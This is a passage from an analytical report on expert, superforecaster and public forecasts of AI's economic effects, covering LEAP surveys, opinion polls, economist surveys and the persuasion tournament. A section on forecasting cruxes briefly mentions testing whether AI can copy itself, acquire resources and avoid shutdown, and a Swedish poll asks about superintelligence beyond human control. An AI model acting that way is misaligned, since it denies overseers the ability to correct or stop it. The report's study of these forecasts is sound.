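The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, superforecasters would now expect about 2.5 times as much impact as before, experts 1.6 times and the public 1.2 times.

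About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. The clearest change was in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" by 2026.

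LEAP will never score these answers, because the researchers consider the question too subjective to settle. The levels also don't correspond to specific rates of economic growth. Electricity is at level 8, and Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of a normal technology. The Industrial Revolution is at level 9, but in its early decades Britain's economy grew slowly by modern standards. Someone could therefore put AI at level 9 without expecting double-digit growth. Someone who expects AI to match the Industrial Revolution eventually might still choose a lower level for 2040.

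### How widely people will use AI

The third survey, in 2025, asked about the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The median expert said 18% and the median member of the public said 10%. A quarter of experts said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more.

The question gave 2% as the starting point, so the experts were predicting a ninefold rise, to 18%. A newer version of the study behind the 2% figure put the share at 1.6% to 6.6% in November 2024. A rise to 18% from the midpoint of that range, 4.1%, would be a little over fourfold. Panelists might have given higher forecasts if they had seen the newer estimate.

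The formula that Bick and colleagues used turns these forecasts into a rough estimate of productivity. With a gain of 25% in each hour of AI use, the median expert's forecast implies:

(18% − 4.1%) × 25% ≈ 3.5%

That is about 0.6 percentage points a year over the six years to the end of 2030. The public's forecast implies about 0.2 points a year, and a forecast of 30% implies about 1.1. So even the most optimistic quarter of experts could easily hold the normal technology view.

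The 25%, from trials of older models, may be too low for 2030. More importantly, the question covers only hours that people work, which leaves out work that AI agents do alone. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to how much work AI will do, though it is a good guide to how many people will work with AI. If a company gave all its bookkeeping to agents, its bookkeepers' hours would disappear from the measure, and the share of hours with AI use might even fall.

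The groups ranked differently on other questions about adoption. Experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024, while the public expected 12% and superforecasters 8%. But superforecasters were the most optimistic about new drugs. They expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

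Experts also expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The question didn't mention AI as a cause, so part of the difference could reflect other worries about the economy.

### Later surveys on growth and damage

The panel answered questions about the economy again in its tenth survey, in June and July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The 5% forecast is close to the 5.3% that AI experts gave Karger and colleagues for the United States in the late 2040s under the same assumption. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance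 that growth in advanced economies would reach 10% or more.

Experts expected poorer countries to gain less from AI. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median forecast for 2050 is close to 6%, even if AI progresses rapidly. Some panelists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, which would keep poor countries from developing through manufacturing, as many have done.

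To value benefits that GDP mostly misses, the same survey also asked panelists to forecast how much money the average American chatbot user would want in return for giving up AI for a month. The median forecast for 2026 was about $450, or $5,400 a year. At that value, 50 million users would get benefits worth $270 billion a year, almost 1% of US GDP, but GDP would include only what they paid. The panelists were guessing how other people would answer, and they noted that a minority of very keen users pulls the average up.

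The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts also expected Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of current US output. It excludes unreported losses, but it supports the view that cyberattacks alone probably wouldn't keep growth below double digits.

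### When AGI will arrive

The eighth survey defined AGI as an AI system that anyone can buy and that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is a high standard. An AI that was better than nearly all programmers, accountants and lawyers but only an average diplomat wouldn't meet it. But it doesn't require robots, so AGI could arrive while people still did all the plumbing.

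The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they will, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they agree by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

The 2050 date is a conditional forecast, so it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives an approximate overall forecast:

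| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, so a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the typical expert's confidence.

The panel's dates are decades later than the one in "AI 2027", which forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since an AI could be superb at AI research and still be bad at many other jobs. But people who expect superintelligence think such an AI would learn those jobs within a year or two, so most of the gap is a disagreement about how quickly ability in one field spreads to the rest.

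The panel also forecast when an AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, a date that is much easier to check. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

The experts' answer fits poorly with their own short-term forecast. When the survey began, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with this success rate. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight by the middle of 2030 would mean slowing to one doubling in almost three years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown, but it seems more likely that many chose a date that felt reasonable without working out the trend. Superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to one doubling every 15 months.

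The slower forecasts soon looked doubtful. On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. Even if the length doubled only once a year, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. This doesn't show that the AGI dates are wrong too, because software is one of the fields where AI improves fastest. But the panel has underestimated AI before, and its 2025 forecasts for mathematics have already proved much too slow.

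### Predicting the panel instead of the world

Some of LEAP's questions are about what panelists will say in the future. In the first survey, panelists read much the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as in the economic survey, then predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although experts were forecasting panelists' choices, not the probability of each scenario.

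Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. Another user, titotal, then showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that even a perfectly logical expert would give different answers to the two questions.

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of panelists to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is:

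(20% × 90%) + (80% × 10%) = 26%

Omar is sure that progress will be moderate, but he thinks 26% of panelists are easily impressed and will call it rapid. He gives the same answer as Carla, though he thinks there is no chance of rapid progress.

If every expert shared Carla's view of the panel, an average answer of 23% would mean only a 16% chance of rapid progress. That is close to the probabilities Karger and colleagues got when they asked economists (14%) and AI experts (16%). The match may be a coincidence, because different people answered and that survey's question was also about a panel's choice.

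No one can tell from the 23% what the experts really believe, because many of them probably misread the question. It came with more than three pages of description, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to answering the simpler question by mistake. The public's average was 26%, slightly above the experts', even though the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. Confusion about the question may be one reason.

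The researchers sensibly chose wording that lets them score the forecasts. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, also argued that a panelist who will always see rapid progress can still give useful information about what everyone else will say. titotal replied that one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel, and suggested asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding questions that the researchers can score.

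Murphy and colleagues corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger said the error has no large effect on the paper's main findings, and titotal accepts that it doesn't invalidate the rest. That seems right, since the forecasts for work hours and self-driving cars don't depend on how panelists vote. But the mistake affected one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, the kind journalists and governments are most likely to quote.

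Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus put the arrival of a reliable household robot in 2032. Respondents who expected less still had to treat "slow" as the best match. The 28% the average expert gave the slow scenario therefore covers everything from a complete standstill to fairly impressive robots.

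The AGI question has a milder version of the voting problem. Forecasters do give a probability, but it is the probability that the panel will agree AGI exists. Checking whether an AI beats top professionals in every office job could take years, and people might argue about the results for even longer. If the panel took five years to agree, a forecast of 2050 would mean that AGI arrived in 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary also describes the question in two ways. The main text gives the 90th-percentile definition, while a footnote refers to AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

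Good Judgment, a company that maintains the list from which LEAP recruited its superforecasters, has complained about another of the institute's summaries. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that a blog post about the fifth survey made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. The company has an interest in the subject, since AI could compete with its forecasters. Still, it is safest to read the exact question before quoting a number from LEAP.

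### How wording moves the dates

Surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording can matter. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for when they could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

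One possible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of short, separate pieces of work, while "every occupation" makes them picture a surgeon or a head teacher. Researchers in these surveys also tend to give later dates when asked for the chance of a milestone within a certain number of years than when asked for the year in which its chance reaches 50%.

These effects can be larger than real changes of opinion. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That was a large shift for a single year, but less than a fifth of the 69-year gap between answers to the two wordings. Comparing LEAP's 2050 with the earlier survey's 2047 therefore can't show whether experts have become more or less cautious. LEAP would give much better evidence of a change if it asked the same people its own AGI question again,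 as it did with the Richter scale.

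## Opinion polls: whether people expect AI to be good for the economy

Most opinion polls ask whether AI will be good or bad, while LEAP asks its panelists for dates and percentages. The polls' question takes seconds to answer, so pollsters can reach thousands of people who would never spend hours on a forecast. The results reflect the public's mood well but are a poor guide to how much economic change people expect.

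News reports often merge three questions:

- How large will AI's effect on the economy be?
- Will the effect be good or bad?
- Who will gain from it?

People who disagree completely about how powerful AI is might both tell a pollster that it will be bad for the economy. A bookkeeper might expect AI to double the country's output in 15 years, but also to put her out of work and make a few shareholders very rich. Her neighbour might think AI is a fad that will waste investors' money.

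### The public and AI experts

The best-known comparison of the public with experts is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024. It recruits its panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, so people can't sign themselves up, and it interviews some members by telephone. This makes its sample more representative than the paid online volunteers who forecast growth for Karger and colleagues. Even so, the response rate is only 3% once people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out are counted.

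To find experts, Pew Research Center listed people who had presented or published work at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. It emailed 7,933 of them, and 1,013 took part. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading research meeting, as well as the AI in Finance Summit New York and a conference on government policy and law. Pew's "experts" could therefore include people who train language models, lawyers who study bias and managers who gave talks about chatbots in banking, and they didn't have to know anything about economic growth.

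| Over the next 20 years | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 5% | 19% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |

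The gap between experts and the public on the economy is far too large for the choice of experts alone to explain it. For example, most of the experts who replied were men, and 74% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, compared with 57% of the women. But equal numbers of men and women would have lowered the overall figure only from 69% to about 66%.

The question in the second row was about how people do their work, not the number of jobs. Someone could expect AI to make accountants' work more pleasant and also halve the number of accountants. When asked about the number of jobs, the experts were much less optimistic. Twice as many expected fewer jobs as expected more, and the gap between experts and the public was half as large.

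About half the public didn't lean either way on AI's effect on the United States as a whole, so the low share expecting benefits doesn't mean that everyone else expects harm. Of the adults polled, 17% chose positive and 35% negative, while 33% expected good and bad effects in equal measure and 16% weren't sure.

The experts were more optimistic than the public even though they were also more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in some occupations. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers and 38% expected fewer for lawyers, compared with 33% and 23% of the public. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Many experts apparently expect AI to replace a lot of workers and still think it will be good for the economy.

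Most of the public (64%) expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but only 17% thought it was very likely to make people more productive. These answers seem inconsistent, because if AI lets a company make the same products with fewer workers, output per worker rises, which is what economists mean by higher labour productivity. The most likely explanation is that most people took the productivity question to be about whether AI would help them get more done, not about output per worker. Their answers may therefore not be directly comparable with economists' productivity forecasts.

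The survey is more than two years old, but one of its headline results has hardly changed. In 2024, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, according to eWeek. By August 2026 the public's figure was 52%, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. AI improved enormously in between, so this question is a poor measure of how capable people think AI is. Other answers became more negative. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on an October survey in which more people worried that AI was moving too fast.

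### Faster growth without more jobs

The first edition of the Axios-CivicScience AI Sentiment Index combined six measures from an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026: quality of life, society, jobs, economic growth, support for developing AI and support for new data centres. The overall score was 41.8 out of 100, which Berkowitz describes as broadly negative. Economic growth was the only measure on which positive answers outnumbered negative ones.

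Each measure has a net score, the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. Faster economic growth scored +10 and more jobs scored −30.4. A score of +10 could mean that 55% of answers were positive and 45% negative, or that 40% were positive, 30% negative and the rest neutral. The score doesn't measure how much faster people expect growth to be, so someone who expects 2.1% growth instead of 2% counts the same as someone who expects 20%.

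The headline about a "jobless AI boom" also slightly overstates what the scores show. If the same people answered both questions, a 40-point gap means that at least a fifth of them were more positive about growth than about jobs. The scores don't show how many people expect both a boom and no new jobs. A person who thinks AI won't change the number of jobs would also give a negative answer about job creation, without expecting any losses.

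Berkowitz interprets the gap as a difference between the effects people expect AI to have on society and on individuals, but both statements are about the whole country. Respondents may think that an economy can grow without hiring, as happens in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

Only 21% of Pew Research Center's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, which seems to conflict with the index. The two polls are two years apart and used different samples, but the wording could explain much of the difference. "Faster growth" is a prediction about output, while people asked about "a positive effect on the economy" may also think about wages, prices and whether they will have a job. Someone could therefore expect AI to speed up growth but not to have a positive effect on the economy.

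### Disliking AI and expecting it to matter

Several other polls from autumn 2026 measure dislike of AI or worry about it. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

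Neither result shows that people expect slow progress. People who say AI is developing too fast usually think it is developing quickly, although someone who would prefer no AI at all might call even slow progress too fast. Some evidence also suggests that pessimists expect bigger effects. In Anthropic's survey, US workers who thought AI could do more of their job also expected higher unemployment.

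Public dislike of AI could still slow its spread. About two thirds of the people in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed having one in their own community. The economists consulted for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) expect local resistance to data centres, along with higher utility costs and few new jobs. Forecasters should therefore treat public hostility as one possible cause of slow diffusion, but they shouldn't assume that hostile respondents predict it.

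Fewer polls cover who will gain. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked US adults and a group of technology experts about AI's effects by 2040. Among the experts, 70% expected AI to affect wealth inequality more negatively than positively, compared with 37% of the public. The public was more pessimistic about employment opportunities, with 55% expecting a mostly negative effect, compared with 43% of the experts. The experts weren't a scientific sample, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern is plausible, because people who live on a wage would notice a lost job long before a change in the distribution of wealth.

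### When Swedes expect AI to transform society

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked Swedish adults whether AI would cause each of six developments and, if so, when. They invited a random sample of 4,046 people between June and October 2024, first online and then with a paper questionnaire, and 1,026 replied. Respondents who expected a development chose a period for it, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

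| Development | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Major rise in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 10% | 1% | 61% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 16% | 4% | 60% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |
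| AI performs all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |

For each of these things except medicine, most people said it would never happen. The paper's summary says that Swedes projected human-level AI "beyond 20 years", but only 5% chose that period in the detailed results. A large majority said AI would never do all jobs as well as people. Among those who thought it eventually would, the median answer was 11 to 15 years.

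More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every job as well as a human. Some might consistently believe that an AI could escape human control and still be worse than people at some jobs, such as nursery teaching. The result could also mean that many respondents hadn't thought much about either question. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how informed the guesses were. They also suspect that asking about "all types of jobs" made people more sceptical, since AI researchers give much later dates for whole occupations than for tasks.

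The questions asked about large changes. The unemployment question, for example, asked about a "very large increase", so a person who expected a moderate rise would have to answer no. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will raise incomes by 5% over 20 years, a view close to Acemoglu's, would probably be among the 60% who said never when asked about living standards.

### How statisticians find types of people

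The researchers then sorted respondents into types using latent class analysis, which assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups. For any given question, all members of a group have the same probability of saying yes, though their actual answers can differ. Without predefined groups, a computer starts with random estimates of each group's size and probabilities. It calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group, uses those figures to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The result is the set of groups that best reproduces how often each combination of answers occurred.

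Five yes-or-no questions have 32 combinations of answers. The researchers left out the question about AI doing all jobs because they considered it neither good nor bad in itself. They settled on three groups, and the table shows each group's probability of saying yes to four of the five questions.

| | Optimists | Ambivalents | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 47% | 42% | 11% |
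| Medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Worse democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |

The fifth question was about uncontrollable superintelligence, which 65% of ambivalents but only 11% of optimists expected.

Take a respondent who expects medical breakthroughs but none of the other three outcomes in the table. To see where this person belongs, multiply each group's size by its probability of giving each of those answers. For optimists that is:

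47% × 0.96 × 0.40 × 0.79 × 0.86 ≈ 12%

The same calculation gives about 2% for ambivalents and 2% for sceptics. The computer would therefore class this respondent as an optimist, with a probability of almost three quarters, even though they think AI will barely affect the economy.

The number of groups depends partly on the analyst. More groups always allow a closer match to the answers, so statisticians subtract a penalty for each extra number the computer has to estimate. A fourth group would add six such numbers: its size and five probabilities. Four groups scored best on one common measure, which subtracts 2 points for each number, or 12 in total. Three groups scored best on another, which subtracts about 7 points for each number in a sample of this size, or roughly 41 in total. The researchers chose three because that version was simpler and easier to interpret, and passed a further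 test of fit that the four-group version failed. The choice was reasonable, but a fourth group might have separated people who fear unemployment from people who fear superintelligence.

The method would produce groups even if opinions varied smoothly from one person to the next, without forming distinct clusters. Different questions would also produce different groups. None of the five questions was about how quickly firms will adopt AI, so the groups can't match the normal technology, transformative AI and superintelligence views.

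People then choose names for the groups. The "ambivalents" mostly expect mass unemployment, damage to democracy and machines beyond human control, and fewer than a third expect better living standards, so "worried" would describe them at least as well. They also expect far more dramatic change than the optimists do, which is another reason not to confuse pessimism about AI with doubts about its power. The researchers point out that the "sceptics" might simply be uninterested. With different group names, the same data would produce a headline about two in five people being alarmed instead of one about a country of optimists.

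### Polls of economists

On 18 October 2026 the *Financial Times* published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. Of these, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to get significant growth and productivity gains from AI over the next ten years, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Most didn't expect lasting mass unemployment, although some administrative, customer service and junior professional work would change. SETN's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, calls the assessment extremely optimistic.

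That is too strong. With 94 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true share among all economists could easily be half or less. The question was also about how many countries will gain. An economist who expects AI to transform the United States and China but leave everyone else behind wouldn't be among the 54%, while one who expects half a percentage point of extra growth across the G20 might be. The result fits the normal technology view at least as well as it fits the transformative AI view.

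An earlier *Financial Times* survey, from January 2026, asked about the US lead in productivity. Only 21% of 183 respondents expected it to shrink, according to Semafor's *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity* (2026). The two results are compatible, because many countries can gain while the United States stays ahead.

Economists seem less worried about jobs than the 64% of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But the number of jobs could fall over 20 years without mass unemployment, especially if many older workers retire. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public even expected a slightly smaller fall in labour force participation than economists did. That sample of the public wasn't representative, but the result suggests that the public can give pessimistic answers in opinion polls without forecasting especially bad outcomes.

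Economists can also give different answers for different periods. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed on 30 November 2026 expected growth to continue, most often dated the next recession to 2029 or later, and thought a collapse in AI spending was its most likely cause. Someone could hold that view and still expect AI to make the G20 richer by 2036. The Pew comparison covered the next 20 years and the *Financial Times* survey the next ten, but the statement in the Axios-CivicScience index, "AI will lead to faster economic growth", doesn't specify a period.

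## What happened when the groups argued, and when events tested them

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether good arguments would change people's minds about AI. It gave superforecasters and experts four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Events have since settled some of the questions they argued about, and most people had expected too little of AI. The question about economic growth is still open.

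### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts and revised them after reading other people's. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so on distant questions participants could earn rewards by predicting the other group's answers. To do that well, they had to understand the other group's best arguments.

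One question was whether world output, adjusted for inflation, would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster's probability fell from 5% to 2.5% over the discussion, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%, so the gap grew from fivefold to tenfold.

The 25% is a shaky number. Only some of the 80 experts worked on AI, and the figure comes from just five people in the breakdown by Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Experts of all kinds gave 19%. In the months after the tournament, the institute put the question again to a larger group, along with two related ones:

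| Median answer after the tournament | 78 superforecasters | 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 5% |

The two groups almost agree in the last row. But the survey defined transformative AI as growth above 15% in some year, so the second and third rows describe the same event, which can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The AI experts still rated it three times as likely by 2070, probably because the words "transformative AI" made them think of a different future. The wording seems to have changed their answers more than four months of argument changed anyone's.

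The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Dividing the table's second row by its first suggests that superforecasters gave 15% growth a 29% chance if AGI arrived, while AI experts gave it 75%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the groups apparently differed more about what AGI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. Economists in the institute's 2026 survey disagreed in much the same way.

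Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to agreement on when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a system that could, among other things, pass a long and hostile Turing test. Hadshar reports that their dates were 38% less spread out at the end than at the start. The AI experts' dates became 35% more spread out, though only nine of them answered.

### Eighty hours on one question

Participants may never have argued about AI properly, because they had dozens of questions to discuss. Some of the experts may also not have known much about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with.

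The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and a single subject. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11, one sceptical of the risk and one worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, each participant spent 25 to 100 hours reading, writing and talking by video. The median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

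The 22 people were arguing about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The sceptics' median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Asterisk treats the result as further evidence about growth, which was not the question they debated.

Even the second change had little to do with the debate. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that six people in the worried group lowered their forecasts. Three of the six explained that they were reassured by the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

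Someone can expect 30% growth and no catastrophe, so nobody knows whether 80 hours of argument would change people's views on growth. But when the participants searched for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change their minds, AI's near-term effect on the economy didn't seem to be a strong one. The best shared crux was whether testers would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair, one person from each group, by only 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

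The two groups also agreed about a good deal, including that AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90%, the worried group at 88%). But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

### Why argument changed so little

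Asterisk's explanation is that people start from very different beliefs and the arguments are too weak to overcome them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how this could happen without anyone being unreasonable:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier it would be if explosive growth were coming than if it weren't. Suppose that a superforecaster at 2.5% and an AI expert at 25% both read an argument with a strength of 2:

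| | Before | Odds before | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | 2.5% | 1 to 39 | 2 to 39 | 4.9% |
| AI expert | 25% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 22.5 to 35 percentage points. Moving the superforecaster to 25% would take evidence with a strength of 13.

Growth theory doesn't supply anything that strong. The essay's example is the 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti, in which growth rises above 20% a year under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. Sceptics and believers can both accept such a model, but they learn almost nothing from it until someone shows which assumptions hold.

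The essay's author is a sceptic who took part in an earlier *Asterisk* debate on explosive growth, and admits that calling an argument weak because it failed to persuade is nearly circular. The explanation also leaves out the other side's opinion, which a careful reasoner would take into account. A superforecaster who learns that informed people say 25% should probably raise their estimate a little, but the superforecasters' median fell.

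That is why the tournament's organisers doubt that participants were reasoning in this way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence concerns one side of a debate on risk, so it does little to explain why superforecasters doubted explosive growth, although their forecasts for 2100 could not be checked soon either.

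Both explanations fit another pattern in the tournament. According to Astral Codex Ten, superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts where good past data existed, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened before.

Moll and Imas's main explanation is that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings. This fits Anthropic's staff, whose company runs AI agents around the clock. It fits the tournament much less well, because forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out, when very few workplaces depended on AI. Economists can make the same mistake in the other direction, since the data they work with every day show growth of about 2%.

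Their other suggestions are motivated reasoning and the appeal of growth theory's elegant mathematics. People who own shares in AI companies have an obvious motive to make high forecasts, but economists who have published low ones have reputations to protect, and Moll has staked $40,000 on his. None of the surveys measured the effect of these motives. The mathematics can't be the main attraction for insiders such as Aschenbrenner, whose argument rests on trends in computing power.

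Sacher and colleagues suggested that the gap came from different experience of AI. That can't explain the gap in 2022 any better than extrapolation can, but it may explain part of the gap now. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap between superforecasters and experts on the LEAP panel over AI's importance halved in nine months. Both groups had watched AI improve during that time, without holding an organised debate. The public's views hardly changed, even though many people had begun to use AI at work.

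Different starting beliefs seem to best explain the original disagreement, because it appeared before anyone had much experience of modern AI and persisted through every attempt at persuasion. If so, events should change people's minds more than essays do.

### The first results from the tournament

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They included results on four AI benchmarks, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

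| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI in all four cases, and the superforecasters did so by more. Better language models were behind all four results, so the mistakes weren't independent.

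On climate technology, by contrast, both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

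In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate about software that companies could test in a laboratory, but less accurate about equipment that someone had to build and pay for. The climate results are only two examples, but they may be relevant to forecasts of economic growth, which also depends on a great deal of equipment.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

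### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026) made the best-known attempt to score more recent forecasts, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He looked back over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

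| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
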